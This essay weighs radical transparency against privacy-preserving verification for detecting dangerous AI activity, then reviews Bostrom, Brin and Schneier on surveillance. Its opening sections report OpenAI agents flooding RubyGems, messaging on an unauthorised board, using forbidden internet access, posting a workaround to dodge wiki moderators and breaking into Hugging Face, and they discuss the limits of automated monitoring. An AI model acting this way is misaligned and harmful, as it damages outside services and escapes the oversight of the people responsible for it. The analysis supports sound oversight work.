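# Radical transparency and privacy as rival ways to detect dangerous AI activity

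## What has to be detected, and who could see it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. In May 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, flooded RubyGems, the package service for the Ruby programming language, with more than 2,000 packages, and RubyGems closed sign-ups for four days. According to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement only in September, after three outside researchers published their evidence.

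Security companies had noticed the flood at the time and named it GemStuffer, but they could not work out what it was for. The victim could see the activity without knowing whose it was. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI staff realised their own AI was responsible only when the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the trail.

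Two rival schools of thought propose ways to detect dangerous AI activity sooner. Radical transparency would make most activity, whether people's conduct, agents' actions or AI research, visible by default to everyone or to a powerful watcher. The other school would keep data private and use secure hardware, cryptography and checks on computing power to answer only the questions that safety requires. Both accept that somebody must be able to detect dangerous activity, but they disagree about who that should be and how much else they should learn.

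### Models, chips and weights

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training produces or changes these weights. Computers work through huge amounts of text, or through scored practice tasks, and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs improve. Inference means running a finished model to get outputs, such as a reply in a chat. An agent is a model run in a loop by software that carries out each step the model chooses and feeds the result back in.

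Training and inference both need compute, the computing power of specialised chips, most of which are in data centres. Training a leading model uses a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. Generating one reply takes almost no compute by comparison, but generating millions at once can use just as many chips as training.

Whoever has the weights can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access, so every request passes through their machines. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. No company then handles the requests, so there is no central record of who asked for what, and nobody can recall the copies.

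People who want to monitor AI are interested in compute because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on the most capable general-purpose models, gives five reasons to track compute: these models need it, large clusters are easier to detect than data or algorithms, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and few companies have much of it. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

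The measuring is plain arithmetic. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and suppose they run at 40% of capacity for thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^25 operations

Even at full capacity, the total could not exceed 2.6 × 10^25. An inspector who knows only the number and type of chips and the length of time can therefore calculate an upper limit on the size of any training run without looking at the code. The inspector cannot tell from this information whether the chips trained a model at all.

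### Three kinds of dangerous activity

A security strategy might need to detect the training of a dangerous model, the running of agents that do harm, and people's misuse of models. The evidence for each is in a different place, and much confusion in the debate arises because people propose a tool that suits one as though it covered all three.

Training a model leaves evidence mainly through the chips it uses: hardware deliveries, a building, an electricity supply and perhaps a rental contract. The company also has internal logs of the run. At this stage the model has harmed no one, and there may be no conversations to read. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks outsiders can verify, now or soon, how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, how it is split between training and inference, and where the training data came from. It does not think they can yet verify a model's inner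 workings. Evidence about compute can therefore show that somebody is building a large model, but finding out whether the model is dangerous requires testing it.

Chip use provides almost no evidence that an agent is harmful, because an agent that breaks into a server uses chips in much the same way as one that books a hotel. The evidence is in the operator's log of each action, which often includes the reasoning text the model wrote beforehand, and in the records of any outside services the agent used. Effects in the world, such as a crashed website, are also evidence.

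A company can have logs of dangerous AI activity and still not notice it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first improvised message to one another to May 12. One internal team saw such messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage on July 5 did not know what those findings meant. A security alert went off on July 19, and OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on July 20. It told the public on July 21, ten weeks after the first message and five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

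Misuse by people shows up in conversations, in the prompts a person types and the model's outputs. If a company runs the model, the conversations pass through its servers and it can read them. If the person runs an open-weight model at home, outsiders can see only the effects, such as malicious software, a fraud, or an odd order for laboratory supplies. Conversations are also the hardest evidence to interpret, because a student and an attacker may type the same question, and they are the most intimate. The dispute over privacy is therefore sharpest here.

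### What changes when there are very many agents

A company can start thousands of copies of one model in an afternoon, all with the same skills and blind spots, whereas human burglars have to teach each other their tricks. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that took part in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, reported that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

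A reviewer who gave each of those items one minute would need 29 working weeks, whereas the agents needed days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, calls this "oversight saturation", meaning that agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can meaningfully review.

Machines therefore do the first review. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that by March 2026 OpenAI had used one of its models for five months to review tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts for human review. Many of these were deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity level. That is fewer than one session in ten thousand, few enough for a small team to review, but what people know about the rest depends on how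 accurately the filtering model classified them.

It can also be hard to tell who runs an agent. Researchers at MIT examined 30 agents and found that 21 do not tell users or third parties that they are AI, so websites mostly mistake their visits for human ones, as Gizmodo reported. RubyGems could not tell who had written the packages it received, and the case against OpenAI began with clues such as the letters "oai" in hundreds of package names. Volunteers who call themselves Swarmchasers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. They can usually read what the agents posted but cannot tell who ran them, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), which adds that much of this lacks independent confirmation.

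The problem also arises inside a single organisation. When agents hand work to one another, no single record covers everything that happened, so an investigator may be unable to establish which agent caused what. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that an agent receiving a request tends to assume that somebody has approved it, and that groups of agents can behave in ways no member does when tested alone. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant suspected that "we're just going to lose track/control" of millions of agents, and the events of that summer fit this suspicion fairly well.

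### Four arrangements, by who sees what

Most proposals for detecting dangerous AI activity are versions of four arrangements, or mixtures of them.

| Arrangement | Who sees the activity | What the watched can see of the watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Those who carry it out, and some of their suppliers | There is no watcher |
| One-way surveillance | An authority | Nothing |
| Reciprocal or public transparency | The authority, or everyone | The authority's own conduct |
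| Disclosure of selected answers | Nobody outside; a verifier gets answers to agreed questions | Which questions it asks, and what it learns |

Suppose a drug company's agents rent 10,000 chips, the number in the earlier calculation, from a cloud provider for a month. The agents might be using them to simulate molecules, train a new model, or run many more agents.

Under secrecy, the company and the cloud provider know of the rental, though the provider may know little beyond the number of chips and the bill. If the agents placed the order on their own, the company's managers may first learn of it from the bill. Everyone else depends on a leak, visible damage, or the company admitting it. The situation in the summer of 2026 was similar. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known for weeks about a swarm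 of the company's agents on a German programming wiki, and that OpenAI confirmed the matter only after Reuters published its story.

One-way surveillance would send the contract, the logs and perhaps the data itself to an authority. The authority's analysts could recognise an illegal training run within days and stop it. They would also have the company's unreleased drug candidates and its patients' records, and the company could not find out who had looked at them. The public could not tell whether the authority had missed something.

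With public transparency, the rental goes into a register that anyone can search, with the agents' logs attached. A rival firm, a journalist or a volunteer may catch something an official overlooked. But the rival also gets the research for free, and if the logs contain instructions for making something lethal, anyone can read them. Reciprocal transparency can be narrower. It requires that the company can watch the authority, for instance by seeing who read its file and why, but not that the public can read the file too.

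Even when dangerous AI activity is public, detecting it requires somebody to look, understand what they are seeing, and know whose it is. Agents made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki, which was a public site. A human moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and cleaned them up as spam, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, and around 13,000 more edits followed in the week from June 16. Public reports did not tie the edits to OpenAI until September.

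Under disclosure of selected answers, the company and a verifier agree on the questions in advance, such as whether the chips are in the building the company named, whether they carried out a training run above the permitted size, and whether the resulting model passed a required safety test. The verifier receives a yes or a no, with evidence it can check, and never sees data about molecules or patients. Designing such arrangements is called structured transparency. Its weak point is the list of questions, because the verifier may learn nothing about activity they don't cover. If a verifier had asked OpenAI in May 2026 only whether it was training a model above some size, a truthful answer would have revealed nothing about RubyGems.

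### Personal privacy, trade secrets and state secrets

People on every side of this debate use "privacy" for things that have little in common. Personal privacy is an individual's control over who learns about their conduct, health or thoughts, including what they tell a chatbot. Commercial secrecy protects a company's model weights, training methods and plans. Companies keep these secret mostly for profit, but protecting weights also serves safety, since a thief could run the model. State secrecy covers matters such as how many chips a country's military has and how it uses them.

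An argument for one of these does not apply to the others. OpenAI's agents on the German wiki were cheating on the company's own evaluation tasks, so protecting users' privacy was not a reason to keep quiet about them. Likewise, a good argument for making AI companies publish their research does not give anyone a right to read what citizens type.

States have long revealed some things and hidden others. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave their missile silos open to each other's satellites, which revealed limited information and let each side confirm that the other was keeping its promises. *Security without Dystopia*, an essay by the technology researcher Eric Drexler, uses this example and treats state secrets separately from citizens' privacy. With AI, it may be harder to separate what can be revealed from what must stay hidden. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns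 that basic facts about the location or capacity of chips could give away strategic information.

One log can contain all three kinds of secret. If an official at a defence ministry has a commercial model summarise a soldier's medical file, the log contains details of the soldier's illness, the ministry's business and perhaps the company's confidential instructions to its model. Anyone writing a rule about "the data" therefore has to specify which kinds of secret it covers.

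### Deterrence, abuse and reach

The tests for each of these arrangements are whether it deters dangerous AI activity, whether those who run it can abuse it, and whether it can work worldwide.

Deterrence requires that whoever might do harm expects to be discovered and cares about it. A company with a reputation probably does, but AI agents may not. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages, one agent posted a workaround so that the others could carry on, Nolan reported. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with ties to OpenAI web addresses appeared on the site. The Nightingale Collective inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. If so, discovery helped once it reached someone who could stop the agents. Early discovery can also serve as a warning, even if it deters nobody. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found in September that OpenAI's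 agents had already probed Hugging Face on May 13, and argued that catching this at the time could have prevented the July break-in. That is plausible but unproven, since neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers found evidence that the probing was part of the later attack, according to Claims Journal.

A watcher can abuse its access, as when an official reads a critic's messages or an agency passes a company's secrets to a competitor. The party being watched can also influence the watcher. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but it limited them to roughly one week of events and a few days in its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have access at the company's discretion and want to stay on good terms with it. Redwood Research took a more favorable view, noting that OpenAI handed over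 more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views can be right, because a company can grant generous access while still setting the terms and keeping the power to withdraw it.

Detecting dangerous AI activity worldwide is difficult even among allies. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not give the date. Two members of the US Congress had meanwhile asked OpenAI whether there were other cases like Hugging Face, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. These governments are on good terms, and the company is easy to find. A worldwide arrangement would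 also have to cover states that distrust each other, developers who rent their chips abroad, and open-weight models on hardware that no regulator has listed.

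## Watching everyone: central surveillance and reciprocal transparency

An open-weight model on someone's own computer is hard for anyone to monitor. Two older arguments about watching people are relevant to this problem. Nick Bostrom asks what states would have to see to stop a small group from devastating civilisation. David Brin assumes the state will be watching anyway and asks who else should be able to watch. People probably confuse the two arguments because both describe a world full of cameras. But Bostrom is concerned with preventing catastrophe and Brin with preventing tyranny, and a reader can accept either argument and reject the other.

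### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

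Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this quiet, but to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, and so spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but somebody abroad would rediscover the method and some people would hide their materials. Bostrom expects that people would destroy many cities, in some cases just to see what would happen.

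The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

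Bostrom defines the default condition, the world as it is now, by three features. States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

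Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is hard to see how anyone could settle the question. As the physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the hypothesis concerns all possible future technologies, and the danger of each depends on what else exists at the time. Fire, for example, is much less of a threat to a city with fire engines and building codes.

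### From the urn to preventive policing

A technology could be a black ball in several ways. It might make mass destruction easy for small groups, as in the nuclear story. It might give powerful states a reason to strike first. It might give millions of people a reason to do things that are slightly harmful individually but disastrous in total, like a far worse version of global warming. Or it might have a hidden flaw that causes an accidental disaster. Bostrom's case for watching everyone rests mainly on the risk of easy mass destruction, and he argues for it by ruling out the alternatives to surveillance.

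If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 such people. Bostrom finds it plausible that the true share is higher. The threat of punishment will not stop them, since by definition they would act despite it. Censorship fails once other people can rediscover the idea. Controlling materials works when they are scarce, like uranium, but not when they are as common as glass.

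Bostrom also doubts that reducing the number of such people would help much, and his reason is mathematical. Nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require. One might be enough, or it might take thousands. If every power of ten is equally likely, then halving the number of willing attackers moves the world only a short way along the scale:

log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 of a power of ten

Halving the number of attackers lowers it by about 0.3 powers of ten. If the uncertainty covers five powers of ten, that is 6% of the range, so the halving removes about six percentage points of risk. Bostrom's rough figure is 5% or 10%.

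The remaining option is to catch attackers while they prepare, which would require states to monitor people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to plan an act of mass destruction. Bostrom acknowledges that how well this works depends on how long preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether it looks different from innocent activity. It also has to work everywhere, because an attacker can move to a country that does not monitor people. For this reason he pairs preventive policing with strong global governance.

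He also argues that in some scenarios the surveillance system would have to exist before the danger did, perhaps on standby and mostly unused, because a reliable system would take years to build. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill.

AI fits this argument only in part. An AI model that enabled any user to start a pandemic would be a case of easy mass destruction. But Bostrom's own AI example is a race to build machine superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless. He groups this with technologies that give powerful actors a reason to do harm, and he doubts that domestic surveillance would help in such cases. He thinks it might make matters worse, since states with tight control over their own populations have fought the bloodiest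 wars.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive monitoring could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in many directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

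People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. AI and human overseers check on the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers of the full range of ways a government could use such a system. In a footnote he offers a gentler variant, in which 100 randomly chosen citizens see the anonymised feed and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look.

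Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person for a year came to cost around $140, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. With roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The news site Inverse misreported the $140 as the price of each tag rather than a yearly cost per person. The figure was also hypothetical, not Bostrom's estimate of what the system would cost at the time. He thinks that cheaper cameras, storage and computing may soon make the system affordable, and that it might even save money by preventing ordinary crime.

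Bostrom gives no error rate for the software, but at this scale even a low one matters a great deal. Suppose it recognises 99% of the 8,000 would-be attackers and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It then flags about 7,900 attackers and 8 million innocent people, or about a thousand innocent people for every attacker. Bostrom guesses that after the loss of a few great cities, there would probably be strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To reach that ratio, the software could wrongly flag only one innocent person in ten thousand. Freedom officers could clear many people by questioning them over the audio link instead of arresting them, but at the higher error rate they would have to question about 8 million people.

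AI agents pose a further difficulty. Bostrom notes that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see everything people type and everything on their screens. But this works only while a person is at the screen. If an engineer started a thousand agents and went home, a freedom tag would film the engineer starting them but record nothing the agents did overnight.

### What Bostrom endorses

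Bostrom presented the idea in a 2019 TED talk, *How civilization could destroy itself*, and some of the press took it as a proposal. In April 2019 Cherwell, a student newspaper at his university, ran an article headlined *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. But in the same article, Bostrom said that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He told the newspaper that the paper identifies two weaknesses in the present world order and describes what a general ability to survive a black ball would require. He also acknowledged "huge downsides" and massive risks.

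The paper supports him. Bostrom says that his reflections provide a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who puts that probability at 50% therefore has a reason about 25 times as strong as someone who puts it at 2%, but both may still oppose freedom tags. Bostrom does not judge whether the reasons in favour outweigh those against. He says almost nothing about the downsides, partly because he considers them well known.

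Still, the critics who call him an advocate have some basis for it. He writes in his summary for policymakers that a general ability to deal with black balls that make destruction easy would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He also writes that if one malicious act could kill billions, the world could not accept even one state that declined to control its citizens with near-perfect reliability, even if its constitution protected privacy. Both statements are conditional, but people can easily leave out the condition when they repeat them.

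The conclusion also depends heavily on the condition. A technology counts as a black ball only if it devastates civilisation by default, so one that vaccines, filters or some other cheap defence would contain is a grey ball. If we assume a weapon that anyone can make, nothing can block and some people will certainly use, there is little to do except watch everyone. The dispute is over whether such a weapon is possible and how much warning people would have.

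### Tyranny and narrower remedies

A government with freedom tags could suppress any opposition, as Bostrom largely concedes. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people guarded and conventional. A world government might make bad rule permanent, since no rival country would be left to show that something else works better. He also allows that a reliable AI police force might make it easier for a regime to kill much of its own population, which could itself be the devastation that surveillance was supposed to prevent. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that home cameras that police may switch on only with a warrant could work properly for many years and then fall into the hands of people who would use them against the public.

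Bostrom has several answers to the worry that such a system would make tyranny more likely. Designers could require several independent parties to agree for the system to run, and could limit each official to the information the task requires. Building a well-meant system in calm times might also keep a society from building a harsher one in a panic. Even if the risk of tyranny did rise, he thinks it might be worth accepting in exchange for protection against catastrophe.

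The hope for good design is reasonable, but Bostrom claims only that there might be no fundamental barrier to it. He also admits that building early could backfire, because a system built in good faith might inspire imitations without the same safeguards. Weighing the risk of tyranny against the risk of catastrophe is hard because nobody has a good estimate of either probability.

Nielsen asks whether people could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while protecting liberties at least as well as today's societies do. He is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, compared with East Germany's secret police, who knew far less about most people. He thinks obvious improvements are possible, because most surveillance systems have operated with little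 outside oversight and no effective competition. He says he has not yet worked out how to build a provably beneficial system.

Surveillance might also create attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. If surveillance gradually expands and becomes totalitarian, it could therefore increase the number of people who would destroy civilisation.

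This is plausible, though a novel is weak evidence for it. By Bostrom's arithmetic, surveillance would also have to create many more attackers to matter much. If halving the number of attackers removes six percentage points of risk, doubling it adds six. Surveillance would have to multiply the attackers tenfold to add twenty points. By the same arithmetic, Ćirković's proposal to deradicalise potential attackers would reduce the risk little unless it succeeded with nearly all of them.

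Ćirković's other proposal is for researchers to map possible technologies and the links between them before they are developed, so that governments can steer away from the dangerous branches. He compares this to the work of a mechanic, who knows which groups of car parts tend to fail and does not monitor every part. Mapping would be far less intrusive than a freedom tag, but a good map of dangerous technologies would also be useful to an attacker. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information, and Nielsen worries that just naming a dangerous technology may be most of the work of creating it.

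Bostrom also suggests narrower remedies, mostly in biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. Laboratories could check their staff's backgrounds, and suppliers could check their customers. He says it may be prudent to begin with such measures, but warns that they cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a time.

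This comparison is encouraging for the training of the most capable AI models. Training depends on scarce chips, so restricting it is more like restricting uranium than glass, but restricting a model that thousands of people have already downloaded is much more like restricting glass. A government that wants to avoid watching everyone therefore has good reason to act before a dangerous model's weights become public.

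### Brin's two cities

*The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society* (1998) by the physicist and science fiction writer David Brin, describes two cities of the near future. Both have cameras on every lamp post, and street crime has nearly vanished. In one city, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can view any camera on a wristwatch. A woman out walking late checks what is around the next corner, and a parent finds a child who has wandered off. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter is careful about the teenager's rights because strangers may be watching.

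In the open city, homes are private and some other indoor places have no cameras. The transparency is reciprocal because citizens can also watch the police. Cameras in police headquarters, including in the room where officers run the camera network, let citizens check what the officers are looking for. Brin admits he would find it hard to get used to either city, and says he is not claiming that openness is always better than secrecy.

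Much of the chapter had already appeared in *Wired* in 1996. Its argument begins with the prediction that the powerful will be able to watch people no matter what anyone else decides. Brin reported that Britain already had more than 300,000 public cameras, and that a California firm was selling 500 to 1,000 disguised cameras a month at a price that had fallen from $2,500 to $399. He expected cameras to keep getting smaller and cheaper, and the rich, the police and the technically skilled to always have the best ones.

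Brin was largely right about the cameras, but it is less clear that the powerful will therefore see everything, and he says himself that it is still undecided whether any one future is inevitable. Encryption is the main counterexample. The investor and writer Peter McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, notes that the computing power needed to crack a common kind of encryption grows exponentially with the length of the key, while the work of encrypting does not. A citizen can therefore stay ahead of a government's computers with little extra computation, though quantum computing may be an exception. Brin answers that a camera the size of a wasp could sit on the ceiling and watch the keyboard. McCluskey agrees that encryption is vulnerable to spying on people while they encrypt, but a government has to do that room by room.

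Brin concludes from this prediction that privacy laws stop only the weak from watching others. He quotes the novelist Robert Heinlein, who said the chief effect of such laws is to "make the bugs smaller". In the closed city, officials may announce that they have taken the cameras down when they have only replaced them with ones too small to notice. Citizens would then believe they have privacy while the police continue to watch them.

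That is a good reason to distrust a law that nobody can enforce against the police, but a weaker reason to open everyone's life to everyone else. If the problem is that officials may secretly break the rules, the natural remedy is to let outsiders inspect the officials, which does not require letting citizens see their neighbours' movements.

Brin's case for reciprocal transparency is based on accountability. He argues that criticism is the only known cure for error, and that leaders have always hated it. When privacy and accountability conflict, people want privacy for themselves and accountability for everyone else, and the powerful are best placed to get their way. So he wants information to flow in both directions. He also cites economists, including Robin Hanson, who trace many kinds of waste and conflict to one side knowing something the other does not. A war, for example, may begin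 because one side misjudged the other's strength or determination.

McCluskey doubts that secrecy is usually the problem. Large parts of the population openly supported slavery, apartheid and witch burnings, and more cameras would not have stopped them. Politicians who reward campaign donors with sugar import quotas survive publicity because each person harmed loses too little to change their vote. McCluskey is therefore more concerned with helping minorities hide from hostile majorities than with exposing secret plots. His examples show that openness fails where the public sees the abuse and approves of it, but they do not show that openness is useless against officials who lie.

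Finally, Brin argues that openness protects privacy, using a restaurant as an example. Diners rarely stare at one another, partly out of good manners and partly because the other person would notice. If a regulator put paper screens between the tables, anyone could spy through a small hole without getting caught. Brin concludes that people may need accountability to have privacy.

The analogy works if the person being watched can catch the watcher. McCluskey points out that someone who sweeps a camera across the whole room and watches the recording at home embarrasses nobody and risks nothing. Most modern surveillance works this way. In a database, the closest equivalent to a diner looking up and catching someone staring would be a record of each search, visible to the person it was about. Brin hints at this when he wonders whether people might run their own search programs to alert them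 to whoever is watching. Without such records, his open city would be full of invisible watchers, including ordinary citizens.

### Schneier's objection

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) disputes the idea that mutual disclosure keeps things fair. He argues that two people of equal power who reveal their secrets to each other both lose privacy without changing the balance between them, but that equal disclosure has unequal results when one person is much more powerful.

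He gives the example of a police officer who stops a citizen and demands identification. The officer can use the name to search police databases, open a record on the citizen, or add the citizen to a watch list. The citizen may ask for the officer's name in return, but can do nothing comparable with it. Similarly, it would make no sense for a patient told to undress to ask the doctor to undress first.

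Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as the exponent in an equation for the value of new information to that person. He does not write the equation down, but a toy version shows what he means. Suppose the value is i^p, where i is the amount of information and p is the holder's power. The citizen has a power of 1, the police have a power of 3, and each side has 10 units of information about the other. Each then discloses 10 more.

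| | Citizen (p = 1) | Police (p = 3) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units each | 10 | 1,000 | 990 |
| 20 units each | 20 | 8,000 | 7,980 |

Both sides revealed the same amount, but the gap between them grew eightfold. The numbers are invented, but equal disclosure widens the gap whenever the extra information is more useful to the stronger side.

Schneier concludes from this that forcing openness on government is generally good, because it narrows the difference in power between the government and the public, while forcing it on ordinary people is generally bad, because it widens that difference. He therefore supports cameras trained on police officers and cameras in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and opposes programmes that monitor everyone without a warrant or probable cause.

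### The recording of Erik Crespo

His main example is a case from New York. Erik Crespo, aged 17, shot a man in the lift of an apartment building on Christmas Day 2005, and a surveillance camera filmed it. Six days later Detective Christopher Perino questioned Crespo, who secretly recorded the conversation on an MP3 player he had received for Christmas. Afterwards, according to eWeek's *Play It Isn't So*, the police let him give his belongings, including the player, to his mother.

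At the trial, Perino denied under oath that he had interrogated Crespo. ABA Journal's *Cop Charged After MP3 Recording Revealed in Perry Mason-Type Moment* recounts that the defence lawyer kept the recording secret until the cross-examination, then confronted the detective with it. The recording ran for more than an hour and, according to Schneier, captured Perino trying to talk the teenager out of getting a lawyer. Prosecutors, who had earlier offered 15 years, now offered seven, and Crespo accepted.

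They also charged the detective. Police Magazine's *NYPD Detective Convicted of Perjury, Faces Up to 7 Years in Jail* (2009) reported his conviction, and Stashenko's *Police Perjury* (2012) reported that New York's highest court had unanimously upheld the perjury finding. Schneier says that without the recording, it would have been a murder suspect's word against a detective's.

Writers call this sousveillance, or watching from below, from the French *sous*, "under". Steve Mann, Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman used the word in the title of a 2003 paper on wearable recording devices, which Nielsen cites beside Brin and Schneier. The Crespo case involved both surveillance and sousveillance, since the building's camera caught the suspect, whose own device caught the detective.

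The Crespo case does not quite support openness, however, since the recording was so damaging because Perino did not know about it and the defence hid it until he had testified. In Brin's open city, the detective would have known that anyone might be listening and would probably have behaved better. Schneier wants the same thing when he asks why police do not record every interrogation and give defendants a right to the recording. Without that right, Crespo had to rely on a recorder he happened to get for Christmas and on a good lawyer.

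### Brin's reply

Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* answers that unequal power is the problem open societies arose to solve. Brin replaces "information" with "secrets" in Schneier's sentence about the exponent to argue that the powerful gain more from secrets too, then asks which version is more frightening.

His practical remedy is to set elites against each other. Regulators watch business magnates, trade unions watch managers, and lawyers for injured people watch large corporations. Citizens who are weak alone can pool their influence in campaigning organisations or in loose online groups. He has since proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which agents identify and report one another.

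In the toy equation, these remedies raise the exponent on the citizen's side. An organisation that raises its members' power from 1 to 2 makes their 20 units of information worth 400 instead of 20, which is still far below the police's 8,000. A rival elite with a power of 3 can match the police. Similarly, in Crespo's case, the detective suffered no consequences until a prosecutor's office and the courts acted on the recording.

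Brin also asserts that whenever police arrest someone for recording them, judges throw the arrest out "every time". He names no cases, and one counterexample would refute the claim. Even if he is right, the consequences are unequal, because the person recording spends time under arrest while the officer only has to apologise.

Brin's hardest question for Schneier is who counts as powerful. If only elites should be watched, somebody has to define them, and Brin expects elites to write the definition and exploit the exceptions. He challenges his readers to name one time when elites let anyone take away their ability to watch others.

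Schneier can answer part of this, because his proposal assigns cameras to roles and places rather than to individuals. A police interrogation is an exercise of power whoever conducts it, so a law can require a recording without first deciding who belongs to the elite. But somebody must still list the roles, and Brin is right that the powerful will ask for exemptions.

### What each side can keep

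When Schneier republished his essay on his site as *Privacy and Power* (2008), a reader called Karellen argued that Schneier had underestimated how far transparency would go. In Brin's society, the citizen could see every search the officer made, challenge errors in the record and look for a pattern of abuse, and there would be no secret watch list. An anonymous reader replied that this requires enormous trust, because the officer and some friends could keep their list on paper. Karellen answered that paper lists are nothing new and that only databases have made surveillance so powerful. A record of searches would therefore cover most of the new danger, provided the police cannot switch the recording off.

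Schneier's central point, that equal disclosure does not make unequal parties equal, still holds. A right to watch the police is of little use to someone who cannot get a court or a newspaper to act on what they see. The same problem arises between private citizens. Another reader pointed out that an atheist or a gay person living among hostile neighbours has far more to lose from disclosure than the neighbours do, and McCluskey objects to reciprocity for the same reason. In his chapter, Brin offers such a person little beyond his confidence that modern societies have become fond of eccentrics.

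Brin's demand that the watchers also be watched holds up, and Schneier shares it. Brin is also more convincing about enforcement, because a privacy rule that binds the police does little unless outsiders can check whether the police obey it. His case for making ordinary people's lives transparent is much weaker. It depends on his prediction that they will lose their privacy anyway, and even if he is right about that, it shows only that they should get something in return.

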